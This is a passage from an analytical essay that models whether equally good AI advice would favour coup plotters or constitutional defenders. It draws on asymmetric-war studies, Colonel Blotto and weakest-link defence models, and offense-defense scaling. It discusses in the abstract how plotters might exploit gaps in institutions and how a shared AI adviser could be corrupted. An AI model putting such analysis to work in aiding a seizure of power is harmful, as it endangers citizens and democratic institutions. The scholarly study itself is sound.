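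Against guerrillas, matching means barbarism, which Arreguín-Toft argues backfires whenever the aim is lasting political control. French forces used torture to defeat insurgents in Algiers in 1957. When the public learned of it, opposition grew in both France and Algeria, and within four years France had given up the country. A faction that wants to govern after winning would face the same problem.

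Arreguín-Toft recommends training special forces for such wars and preparing the public for a long one, but both take time. Armies train and equip themselves for the war they expect, and the American army in Vietnam had prepared for a land war in Europe. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) cite Algeria, Vietnam and Chechnya as wars in which modern armies recognised their weaknesses late and then could not overcome them. A superhuman adviser would probably have noticed those weaknesses sooner, but it could not have rebuilt the army. Some of the underdog's advantage therefore comes from the stronger side's rigidity, which would persist for a while even with equal advice.

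### Doubts about the explanation

Weak sides have won more often over time. A later book by Arreguín-Toft, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives their share of victories as 11.8 per cent for 1800–49 and 51.2 per cent for 1950–99. He attributes the rise to opposing approaches becoming more common. In the article, they rose from 5.9 per cent of conflicts in the first period to 22.2 per cent in the last. At the win rates in the table, however, that change would add only about six or seven percentage points to the weak side's share, so something else must account for most of the 39-point rise.

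Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. The rebels used guerrilla methods in all of them, so a switch to guerrilla war cannot explain the fall.

Lyall and Wilson blame the change from foot soldiers to vehicles. Older armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often brutally, and so learned who supported the rebels. A mechanised army lives on large bases, brings in fuel and spare parts from outside, and has fewer soldiers to send into villages. It therefore knows less about the population and punishes the wrong people, which drives them towards the rebels. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disagrees, arguing that the political setting changed but the wars themselves changed little.

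Lyall and Wilson also consider Arreguín-Toft's threshold for an unequal war arbitrary and object to his grouping conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars together. His comparison of win rates doesn't control for terrain, type of government or the size of the gap in strength. Some of his coding is also debatable. He gives each war a single code even if the strategies changed during the war, and he describes Vietnam as an opposite-approach war in the article's notes but lists it as a same-approach war in the appendix.

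The causal claim is harder to defend than the coding, because nobody assigns strategies at random. Souva (2007), reviewing the book, suggests that geography, technology, the type of government and the leader's character all influence the choice of strategy. For example, democracies might be less willing to attack civilians and might also lose for other reasons. The wars are also a selected group, since people consider their chances before they rebel, as *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* points out.

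Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, studied civil wars from 1944 to 2004 and found that guerrilla war is a poor way for rebels to win. When lightly armed rebels fought a conventional army, governments won 66 per cent of the wars, rebels won 11 per cent, and most of the rest ended in a compromise. These wars lasted 113 months on average. Conventional civil wars, in which both sides had heavy weapons, averaged 40 months and gave rebels their best chance of victory. Balcells and Kalyvas conclude that guerrilla methods help a weak rebellion start and survive more than they help it win.

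Their figure is far above Lyall and Wilson's, which has governments winning no more than 40 per cent of guerrilla wars after 1918. Both studies define victory in nearly the same way, so the difference probably comes from which wars they count. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single win rate. It is safer to conclude that an unexpected strategy sometimes helps the weak but explains fewer of their victories than the stories about them suggest.

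### Why poorer sides fight harder

Another explanation for upsets is motivation rather than cleverness. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that weak states beat strong ones because they have more at stake. Hirshleifer (1991) makes a similar economic argument in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer sides often gain on richer ones because they devote a larger share of their resources to the struggle.

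*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) restates the model, in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. The fight then determines how they share everything that both have produced. A poor side gives up little by producing less, and it can gain a share of what the rich side makes.

In the simplest version, total output I is the sum of what the two sides put into production, and the ratio form of the contest function sets their shares. If a side has share p and puts F into fighting, one more unit of fighting raises its share by about mp(1 − p)/F, where m is decisiveness. That is worth mp(1 − p)I/F. The extra unit also reduces total output by one, which costs the side p. It stops adding effort when the gain equals the cost:

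F = m(1 − p)I

If one side fought harder, it would have the larger share. Its 1 − p would then be smaller than its rival's, so under the formula it would fight less than its rival, which is a contradiction. Both sides can satisfy the formula only by putting in the same effort. With resources of 60 and 40 and m at 1, each puts 25 into the fight. That leaves 50 units of output, and each side takes 25, so the richer side ends up no better off than the poorer one.

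A very poor side may not have enough resources to match the richer side's effort. The next table gives the equilibrium when the richer side has 80 and the poorer side has 20.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side puts into fighting | Poorer side puts into fighting | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 42 | 8 |

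When m is 1, the poorer side ends with more than the 20 it would have had in peace. When m is 2, it ends with less than 20, but the richer side goes from having four times as much as the poorer side to a little over twice as much. When m is 4, the richer side ends with about five and a half times as much. Fighting stops reducing this ratio when m reaches about 3.2, slightly below the 3.42 that Hwang estimated for battles in the Second World War.

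The poorer side would still have a motive to fight harder if both sides had better advice, and an equal multiplier would leave the figures in the table unchanged. But if advice also raised decisiveness, the paradox could fade and then reverse, with the underdog still fighting harder but getting less for it.

The model assumes that each side can take a share of what they are fighting over. That fits two parties bargaining over a budget better than it fits a general trying to take the presidency, since a general who fails usually gets no share of it.

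### Rulers learn too

Protest movements are underdogs whose methods became well known, so rulers have had time to study them. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, tracks mass campaigns that try to bring down a government or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 per cent since 2010.

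One explanation is that rulers learned that shooting at a peaceful crowd often brings more people onto the streets and makes soldiers reluctant to obey. Many governments now rely more on surveillance, dividing a movement from within and waiting for it to tire, and they copy methods that worked for other governments. If this is the main cause, it supports the fear that a clever method stops working once the strong understand it.

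Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Recent movements have relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which put more economic pressure on a government. Movements can use social media to fill a square within days, before they have built an organisation that could sustain a campaign for months. More campaigns also have a violent fringe, which tends to put off potential supporters.

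Selection may also have contributed. If social media make campaigns easier to start, more campaigns with little chance of success will start, and the success rate will fall even if neither side's abilities have changed. Violent campaigns have done even worse, with about 8 per cent succeeding since 2010, so rulers' countermeasures against peaceful protest cannot be the only cause of the decline.

Equal advice would have different effects under these explanations. If rulers have already learned most of what they need, an adviser would help them little, and the protesters might gain more. If movements are losing because they mobilise too few people and skip the slow work of organising, good advice could help them correct that. But if rulers still make many mistakes, equally good advisers would correct those too.

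### A small test from baseball

Professional baseball shows what can happen to a poor side's clever method once rich sides adopt it. In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 games with a payroll of about $40 million, as many as the New York Yankees won with a payroll about three times as large. Oakland's managers had noticed that other teams underpaid players who were good at reaching base, for example by drawing walks, and had signed such players cheaply.

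Michael Lewis described the method in his 2003 book *Moneyball*. The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer, in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (2006), compared players' salaries with how much each skill contributed to winning. They found that teams had undervalued getting on base but no longer did by 2004. Boston, one of the richest teams, had hired the baseball statistician Bill James, and it won the championship in 2004. Oakland did not have a winning season from 2007 to 2011.

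But poor teams kept finding new methods. Oakland returned to the playoffs in 2012. The Tampa Bay Rays, another team with a small payroll, reached the World Series in 2008 and 2020. In 2020 they lost to the Los Angeles Dodgers, a much richer team whose head of baseball operations had previously run the Rays.

A poor team therefore seems to need to keep finding new ideas, because each one helps only until richer rivals copy it. If all teams had equally good advisers, they might find each idea at the same time, and the poor team would not get even a few seasons of advantage. Political underdogs could be worse off than baseball's, because the league shares some revenue with poorer teams and generally gives weak teams early picks of new players, while a president has no reason to help the opposition recover.

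### The case that underdogs gain most

Underdogs who win through cleverness are memorable but rare. Most weak sides lose, and many of them have poor advice as well as few resources. Equal access to superhuman advice would take away the clever underdog's advantage, but it would also give good advice to underdogs that never had it. Similarly, weaker Go players gained more from AI than the strongest players did.

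Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, applies this argument to citizens. He expects AI to spread knowledge cheaply and fairly evenly, which would help laypeople deal with experts and voters deal with politicians. A voter's AI agent could check a minister's claim against the evidence and what the minister said last year. Politicians who expected such checks would have less reason to make dubious claims. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Volunteers would need an enormous amount of time to do the same job.

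The evidence so far is encouraging but modest. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI made participants more accurate and better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, so AI may not add much for people who already search. Page says the benefit depends on the AI serving the person using it and on competition keeping AI companies from slanting what it tells people.

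He takes the opposite possibility just as seriously. Near the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do that work for a fraction of the cost, with an agent watching every citizen. In this scenario the state gains more from cheap labour than from advice. Citizens could have advisers as good as the government's and still be unable to meet without the government knowing. Giving both sides the same AI would then favour whichever side had been held back more by a lack of what the AI provides.

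How much equal advice helps an underdog depends on how well each side planned beforehand. In an invented example, the stronger side has resources of 6 and the weaker side has 4. Each side's effort is its resources multiplied by its planning skill, which is 1.5 if it plans well and 1 otherwise. The ratio form, with m at 1, converts these efforts into odds. Equal advice then gives both sides the same skill, and it may also raise m to 2.

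| Before the advice | Stronger side wins, before | After skills become equal | If m also rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side plans better | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Both plan equally well | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Stronger side plans better | 69% | 60% | 69% |

Equal skill hurts an underdog that was cleverer than its rival and helps one that was worse advised. If m also rises, the worse-advised underdog ends up exactly where it began.

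Researchers could separate levelling from greater decisiveness by comparing two kinds of contest. When the sides already planned equally well but had unequal resources, there is no skill gap to close, so a higher win rate for the richer side would indicate greater decisiveness. When the sides had equal resources but unequal skill, results that moved towards 50–50 would indicate levelling. Simulated political crises would be the easiest place to try this, because researchers could set the resources, measure each team's planning beforehand and run the same crisis many times. Local elections in which both parties adopt the same AI tools could provide a check outside the laboratory.

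## How should plotters and defenders divide their forces over many fronts?

A struggle for a state happens in many places at once, so a faction that is weaker overall can still be stronger in some of them. An underdog's cleverness often lies in choosing where to fight. The standard model of this choice is the *Colonel Blotto game*, in which two sides split fixed forces over several fronts without seeing each other's plans, and whichever side sends more to a front wins it. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed the game in 1921, and *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) lists later uses in marketing, elections, innovation and network security.

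### Sixty units against a hundred

Suppose the weaker side has 60 units, the stronger side has 100, and each wants to win as many of ten fronts as it can. If both spread their forces evenly, 6 units meet 10 on every front and the weaker side wins nothing. But if the weaker side knows that its rival will spread evenly, it can abandon five fronts and win the other five by putting 12 units on each. It can't win six, because that would take more than 60 units.

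Neither side can safely keep to a fixed plan. If the stronger side spreads its forces evenly, it can lose five fronts, and if it knows the weaker side's plan, it can win all ten. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise, using strategies that the economist Brian Roberson worked out for unequal forces in 2006. The stronger side sends each front a random amount between 0 and 20 units, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side has a 40 per cent chance of leaving any given front empty, and otherwise picks an amount in the same way. Each side must coordinate these amounts across the fronts so that they add up to exactly 100 units for the stronger side and 60 for the weaker.

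Neither side can do better. If the weaker side puts x units on a front, it wins when the stronger side has sent fewer than x, which happens with probability x/20. Each unit therefore wins a twentieth of a front on average wherever it goes, as long as no front gets more than 20, so 60 units win an average of three fronts. The stronger side wins an average of four fronts unopposed because the weaker side leaves them empty. Each of its 100 units adds another 0.03 of a front on average, for a total of seven.

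In general, if the weaker side has w units and the stronger side has s, the weaker side expects to win this share of the fronts:

w / (2s)

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the exact range for this result. With n fronts, the ratio w/s must be above 2/n and no higher than 1, so with ten fronts the weaker side needs more than 20 units against 100. Just below that range, it does slightly worse than the formula implies, winning about 0.67 fronts on average with 15 units instead of 0.75. With fewer than 10 units it wins nothing, because the stronger side can put 10 on every front.

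| Who plans well | Fronts the weaker side wins, on average |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 |
| Stronger side only | 0 |
| Weaker side only | 5 |
| Both sides | 3 |

This underdog does better when both sides have good advice than when both are naive, but worse than when it alone has good advice. The stronger side's equilibrium strategy is safer than spreading its forces evenly, but against a rival who spreads evenly it loses three of the ten fronts on average, whereas an even spread would win all ten.

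Many plans are optimal, because many combinations of troop movements give the right probabilities on each front. But *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017) proves that the value of such a game is the same in every equilibrium, so two advisers with different optimal plans would still arrive at the same split of three fronts and seven.

### How people play it

People generally don't spread their forces evenly, though assuming that both sides do is a convenient starting point. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) tested 128 students with the same ratio of forces as in the example. In each of 15 rounds, one player divided 200 tokens over eight boxes and the other divided 120. The weaker players won 29 per cent of the boxes, compared with a predicted 30 per cent. They often left some boxes empty, in line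 with the theory, while the stronger players usually put something in every box.

The students also played a version with luck, in which a player's chance of winning a box equalled that player's share of the tokens in it. This is the ratio form of the contest function with decisiveness at 1. In equilibrium, both players spread their tokens evenly and the weaker player expects to win 37.5 per cent of the boxes. The students with fewer tokens won 36 per cent. Luck on each front therefore helps the weaker player, whose expected share would fall from 37.5 per cent to 30 if better advice removed that luck.

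Individual players were much more predictable than the averages suggest. When students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, those with more tokens gave a box exactly the same amount as in the previous round 52 per cent of the time. They also tended to put more into a box they had just won. When students faced the same opponent throughout, those with more tokens repeated an amount only about 18 per cent of the time. Among those with fewer tokens, the rate fell from 36 to 24 per cent. Players who varied their allocations more against the same opponent earned more. Repeating a choice did no harm against strangers because they had no way of noticing it.

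Political rivals usually know each other's history, so they are closer to the fixed pairs. As in the two-buildings example, equal advice would probably remove such habits on both sides and leave the average result about where Chowdhury and colleagues found it, because people without advice already divided the fronts in this game almost as perfect players would.

### When the defenders must hold every front

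A government may have a *weakest-link defence*, in which it must hold every front and the plotters need to win only one. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse this contest, again assuming that a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the effort there. Effort now costs money, and neither side has a fixed budget.

Let d be what the constitution is worth to the defenders, a what control of the state is worth to the plotters, and n the number of fronts. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the equilibrium and prove that it is the only one. If d is at least (n − 1)a, both sides commit effort to every front, and the defenders outspend the plotters in the ratio d to a. They hold each front with probability h = d/(a + d), and all of them with probability hⁿ. After subtracting the cost of their effort,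 the defenders' average net gain is

hⁿ × d × (d − (n − 1)a) / (a + d)

This falls to zero when d equals (n − 1)a. With more fronts it stays at zero, and the defenders resist only with probability d/((n − 1)a), otherwise surrendering every front without effort. Clark and Konrad show that even a defensive advantage on each front can't prevent this if there are enough fronts.

Defenders with a net gain of zero can still win sometimes, but what they save is worth no more, on average, than the forces they commit. They surrender at random because neither always resisting nor always surrendering would be stable. If they always resisted, the plotters would commit more, and resisting would take forces worth more than what it saved. If they always surrendered, the plotters would commit almost nothing, and a small defence would then succeed.

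*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) changes one assumption, so that the larger force wins each front with certainty, as in Blotto. The result depends on the defenders' relative strength S, which is d/(na) for a weakest-link defence. If S is 1 or more, the plotters attack with probability 1/S, and half of their attacks succeed. If S is below 1, the plotters always attack, and the defenders resist with probability S. When they resist, they hold out half the time.

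The next table applies both models to a constitution worth 300 to its defenders and a state worth 100 to the plotters.

| Fronts | Constitution survives, with luck | Constitution survives, larger force wins | Defenders' net gain, with luck | Defenders' net gain, larger force wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 169 | 200 |
| 2 | 56% | 67% | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 32% | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12% | 15% | 0 | 0 |

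Extra fronts hurt the defenders badly in both models, even though they care three times as much about the result as the plotters do. With ten fronts, the defenders surrender 67 per cent of the time in Clark and Konrad's model and 70 per cent in Kovenock and Roberson's.

The plotters behave very differently in the two models. In Clark and Konrad's model, they attack every front, because luck on one front is independent of luck on the others and each attack is another chance to win. In Kovenock and Roberson's, they attack at most one front, which they choose at random. The defenders in that model can vary their strength from day to day while keeping all their fronts equally strong on any given day. If an attack with 50 units fails at one front, another with 50 or fewer would fail at any other front too, so the plotters would gain nothing by making it. An adviser to the defenders would need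 to know how much luck each front involves to predict whether the plotters will attack one front or all of them.

### Attackers and defenders in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both models with 96 students. The defender of four targets earned 200 tokens for holding all of them, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for taking at least one. The predictions in the table come from the two models' formulas.

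| Who wins a target | Attacker's prize | Attacker succeeds, predicted | Attacker succeeds, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, in proportion to tokens | 40 | 52% | 51% |
| Chance, in proportion to tokens | 80 | 74% | 68% |
| Larger number of tokens | 40 | 40% | 33% |
| Larger number of tokens | 80 | 69% | 68% |

If perfect advice moved both players to equilibrium, the attackers' success rate would rise by one to seven percentage points in every version. This is small compared with the effect of the prize, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

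The attackers' clearest mistake was in the version with luck, where they should have attacked all four targets but attacked one or none more than half the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that students found it natural to concentrate on one target because one success was enough. Leaving out attackers who spent wildly, those who chose one target would have earned 3.8 tokens on average with the smaller prize and 23.4 with the larger, compared with 6.7 and 29.5 for those who attacked all four. The defenders made no comparable mistake about coverage. With luck and the smaller prize, they protected all four targets 92 per cent of the time, though often some more heavily than others.

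Good advice would also reduce waste, since both sides spent more than was optimal in the models. The average excess ranged from 21 to 47 per cent in the version with luck, and from about 10 to 22 per cent in the other.

Better advice would have made the defenders surrender more often. With the larger prize, they left all four targets unprotected 12 per cent of the time in the version with luck, compared with 17 per cent in equilibrium, and 30 per cent of the time in the version without luck, compared with 37.5 per cent in equilibrium. An adviser that serves its client faithfully maximises the client's net gain, so it might advise a legislature to give in if the legislature can expect to gain nothing by resisting. A constitution could therefore be safer with defenders who resist even when it isn't in their interest.

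The subjects were students playing for about $25 each in sessions of less than two hours, and the experimenters had explained the rules to them. People facing a real plot would first have to work out how many fronts there were.

### Back-ups and shared defences

Defenders can sometimes avoid the extreme case of weakest-link defence by duplicating what they need. Kovenock and Roberson also analyse functions that survive as long as any one of several sites does, such as a parliament that can meet in another city. The relative strength S is then d divided by the product of a and the defenders' *exposure*. Each indispensable site adds 1 to the exposure, and each function with k interchangeable sites adds 1/k. The values below are again 300 and 100, and the larger force wins each site.

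| What the plotters must take | Exposure | Constitution survives |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten single sites | 10 | 15% |
| Both sites of any one of ten functions | 5 | 30% |
| All four sites of any one of ten functions | 2.5 | 58% |
| All ten single sites | 0.1 | 98% |

The sites and stakes are the same in the first and last rows, and both sides plan perfectly, but the constitution's chance of survival rises from 15 to 98 per cent. The number of sites that plotters need matters far more here than any difference in skill in the experiments. Most of the safety in the last row comes from deterrence, since the plotters make an attempt only about 3 per cent of the time.

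Communication networks fall between these extremes, since cutting one link may leave other routes open. In a related model of connected networks, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that attackers randomly pick one of the smallest sets of points whose loss would break the network apart. Here too, the defenders are safer if losing a few points can't break the network apart.

Defenders can also buy something that strengthens every front at once. Kovenock and Roberson's (2010) survey, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, gives the example of a command centre that serves all battlefields at the same cost as one. Such a purchase makes sense whenever it is cheaper than strengthening the fronts separately, so it is more useful to a side that has to defend ten fronts than to a side that attacks one. An AI adviser that every court and garrison could consult might be such an investment. This is one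 reason equal advice might help the defenders more, though it doesn't account for how much the plotters' abilities would grow too.

### Courts, barracks, broadcasters and legislatures

The natural fronts in a struggle for a state are the institutions that can obstruct or approve a seizure of power. Courts can rule it unlawful, army units can refuse to support it, broadcasters can report that it is failing, and a legislature can withhold money and recognition. Whether equally good advice would favour plotters or defenders depends first on how many of these institutions the plotters need, which varies with the kind of coup.

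A self-coup is complete only when no check remains. This resembles the last row of the table, where the plotters have very little chance, yet some leaders have carried out self-coups successfully. One explanation is that in the model all fronts are decided at once, while a leader can capture institutions one at a time and use each to help capture the next.

A military coup may be closer to the first row because, according to Singh, losing one front can lead to losing the others. If a broadcast persuades every garrison that the coup has already succeeded, the separate contests at the barracks hardly matter. The models can't represent this, because in them winning one front never changes the forces on another.

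In a legislature, each member is a front and the usual goal is a majority. The Blotto result is a poor guide here, because a faction that wins an average of three members in ten may never get a majority. Kovenock and Roberson's survey treats majority contests separately for this reason.

Forces in Blotto can also go to any front, which is true of money and computing power but of little else. A general can't use a regiment to win a legal argument, for example. Unused forces also have no value in the game, whereas a general who holds back a regiment still has it the next day. Roberson and Kvasov (2012) drop this second assumption in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game* and find that the equilibria with and without it correspond closely as long as the budgets are not too unequal.

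It is harder to be unpredictable in politics than in the laboratory. A government can change its guard rota every night, but it can't reshuffle its supreme court, whose members are publicly known. Kovenock and Roberson review several models in which the attacker sees the defences before choosing a target. In one, by Marcin Dziubiński and Sanjeev Goyal, the defender designs the network first, and for some costs the best design connects every point to a single well-protected centre. In another, by Robert Powell, only the defender knows which targets are weak. Protecting those targets would help, but it would also reveal to the attacker that they are weak. A superhuman adviser to the plotters would be good at inferring weaknesses from public appointments and budgets, and the defenders' adviser could hide only some of that information.

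In all of these models, the defenders share a single budget and a single plan. Real courts, garrisons and broadcasters have separate leaders, who may each decide alone whether to resist.

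## Does better planning on both sides help attackers or defenders?

People in security often say that attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this to critical infrastructure, where an adversary could get in through a single overlooked software flaw. In a struggle for a state, the equivalent claim is that plotters need only one working plan. This seems to be supported by Clark and Konrad's model of weakest-link defence, in which defenders do worse with each added front. If nothing else mattered, equal advice would favour plotters, because their adviser could search through thousands of plans for one that works.

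### One working plan, one leak

A plot also needs every essential step to work and every member to stay silent, since one informer may be enough for the defenders to stop it. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side in cyber conflict, including that an attack has to get past all the defences and that attackers need only one attack to succeed. Both can be true, because the second applies to attackers who can keep trying. Hackers can often try again easily, but plotters usually can't because a failed coup reveals who they are.

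An invented example combines the two ideas. Suppose that a constitution has 50 weak points and that the defenders cover each one with probability 0.99. A plot has 20 steps, each of which works with probability 0.95. All errors are independent, and the plotters will find an open weak point if there is one. The plot succeeds if at least one point is open and every step works:

(1 − 0.99^50) × 0.95^20 = 0.395 × 0.358 ≈ 0.14

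| Each step works | Each point is covered | At least one point is open | All steps work | Plot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 39% | 82% | 32% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 22% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 5% | 82% | 4% |

If only the plotters improve, their chance of success rises from 14 to 32 per cent. If the defenders then halve their errors, the chance falls to 18 per cent, still higher than before anyone had advice. If the defenders instead cut their errors to a tenth, it falls to 4 per cent. The balance therefore depends on whose errors shrink faster.

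When both sides cut their errors by the same proportion, which side gains depends on how high the error rates were to begin with. Suppose that the plotters start with twice the error rate in the top row, failing at 10 per cent of steps, and the defenders leave 2 per cent of points open. The plot then succeeds 8 per cent of the time. Halving both error rates raises this to 14 per cent, and halving them again lowers it slightly, to 13 per cent. When both error rates are a tenth of those in the top row, it is 4 per cent. The plotters gain more at first because a plan with 20 unreliable steps hardly ever works. Once nearly every step works, they can improve little further, but the defenders can still close more gaps.

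Advisers might also change the number of steps. With the original error rates, a ten-step plot would succeed 24 per cent of the time. But some steps require people to keep a secret, and an adviser can help a general choose whom to tell but can't ensure that those people stay quiet.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal, because errors that occur together help whichever side needs everything to go right. If one careful minister looked after all 50 points, so that they were either all covered or all open, there would be an open point only 1 per cent of the time. If one capable officer ran all 20 steps, so that they worked or failed together, the plot would get through them 95 per cent of the time.

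Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what happens when attackers can try many times against several layers of defence. If each layer fails to stop an attempt with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through all n layers is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If attackers face ten layers of defence that each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attempts give them about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. With 25 such layers, they would need more than a million attempts for the same chance. Fifteen more layers can therefore offset an enormous increase in attempts, as long as attackers have to get through every layer.

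Lohn also considers defences that only delay attackers until someone detects them. If attack and detection speed up equally, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same period. This probably matters little for military coups, because few people can attempt more than one. It could matter more for a president who issues one legally doubtful decree after another and loses little when a court strikes one down.

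### Why growth on both sides can help attackers and then defenders

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models cyberattacks and invasions in which attackers and defenders both invest more. The added investment first helps the attackers and later helps the defenders, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

In the cyberattack model, a piece of software has N flaws, and both sides search for them at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attackers can exploit a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders haven't. If the attackers' effort is A and the defenders' is D, and neither is more than N, the average number of exploitable flaws is

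A × (N − D) / N

The attackers find A flaws, and the defenders have missed a share (N − D)/N of those. The next table assumes ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. Its last column also assumes that each side finds each flaw independently, with a probability of one tenth per unit of effort.

| Effort by each side | Exploitable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% |
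| 5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides make little effort, the attackers find few flaws, but the defenders have missed most of the flaws the attackers find. As both sides make more effort, the attackers at first find more flaws they can use. Eventually the defenders have found so many flaws that the attackers rarely find one the defenders have missed.

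If attackers need only one flaw, however, defenders are in danger until they have found nearly all of them, and the danger grows with the number of flaws. With 100 flaws, the attackers would still have at least one to exploit 63 per cent of the time even if each side found 99 per cent of them. The saying about a single weakness is therefore a fair guide until both sides have found nearly every flaw.

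The invasion model produces the same pattern for essentially the same reason, except that the gaps are thinly held places instead of flaws the defenders have missed. The attackers can concentrate their forces wherever they like, while the defenders don't know where the attack will come and spread theirs evenly. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. Suppose there are ten places, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and attackers need to outnumber defenders by more than two to one to break through. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. That amount rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, falls back to 0.8 with four, and reaches zero with five, because the defenders then have half a unit in every place and the attackers can't fit enough troops into any one place to beat them.

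France's Maginot Line fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost of extending them, and Germany avoided them in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They call all the points where an attack could take place the *attack surface*, and each side's investment at a point its *coverage* there. Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

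- *Local defence superiority:* an attack almost always fails at a point that the defenders have fully covered.
- *Gap exploitation:* at some lower level of investment, the attackers are likely to have much more coverage than the defenders somewhere, which gives them a real chance there.
- *Defensive saturation:* with enough investment, the defenders can fully cover every point.
- *Aggregative success:* the whole attack has a real chance if it succeeds at even one point, and almost none if it fails at all of them.

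Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90 per cent of interceptors hit, then on average one missile out of ten gets through, or ten out of 100. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attackers, unless the ship can fill the air around it with interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Some political attacks may be similar. If every false rumour needs its own rebuttal and a tenth of rebuttals fail, ten times as many rumours and rebuttals will leave ten times as many rumours unrefuted.

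### When both sides find the same gaps

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better, because they can fix what the attackers have found. Suppose three of the ten flaws are so obvious that both sides always find them. With an effort of 5, each side also finds two of the other seven at random, and the average number of exploitable flaws falls from 2.5 to 1.4. If both sides found the flaws in exactly the same order, the attackers would have no flaws to exploit whenever the two sides' efforts were equal, however large those efforts were.

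Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by people. The overlap could be even greater for two factions that consult the same AI model, much as forty copies of one Claude model all chose the number 37. If so, there might be no stage in which growth on both sides helps the attackers.

An example in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* shows how much it matters whether attackers and defenders find the same weaknesses. A strong defensive AI fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker offensive AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a much larger pool, the attackers have probably found something the defenders missed. But if the defensive AI finds everything the offensive one does, the attackers have found nothing they can use.

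Two sides using the same model would still have different information. A general knows which officers owe him favours and can tell his adviser, while the defenders' adviser has to guess. The two advisers' findings should therefore overlap most on gaps in published law and least on personal loyalties.

### Does a constitution meet these conditions?

Saturation requires a list of weak points short enough to finish. A written constitution has a limited number of clauses, but they can interact with each other and with events in so many ways that defenders might never get through them all. Schneier argues in *Entries Tagged "LLM"* that even the best-designed rules are incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous, and that people who want to get around them will find ways.

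Ambiguity may also protect the rules for a while. *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier, 2021) considered it a near-term defence, because an AI needs clear goals and feedback to get better at finding loopholes. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the abilities that make AI good at analysing software almost certainly apply to systems such as the tax code. But nobody can test a constitutional theory on a copy of the supreme court, as a hacker can test an attack on a copy of a program. Both sides' advisers would therefore find many possible gaps without knowing which ones judges or soldiers would let a faction exploit.

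New flaws can also appear during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that none do, and they expect defenders to win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. Suppose that new laws and agencies add four gaps to a constitution every year, and that defenders close half of the open gaps each year. The number open at the start of each year settles at eight, because closing four then balances the four new ones. If defenders close 80 per cent, it settles at five. Even if they closed every gap, each year would begin with four new ones. To do better, they would have to keep gaps out of new laws. The Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* suggests using AI to test tax bills for loopholes before they pass.

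New AI systems would also add weak points. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* says that people make an organisation more resilient because hackers can't control them directly, and warns that replacing them with software could make the organisation more vulnerable. If every court and garrison consulted the same AI adviser, it would strengthen them all, but plotters who corrupted it would expose them all to bad advice at once.

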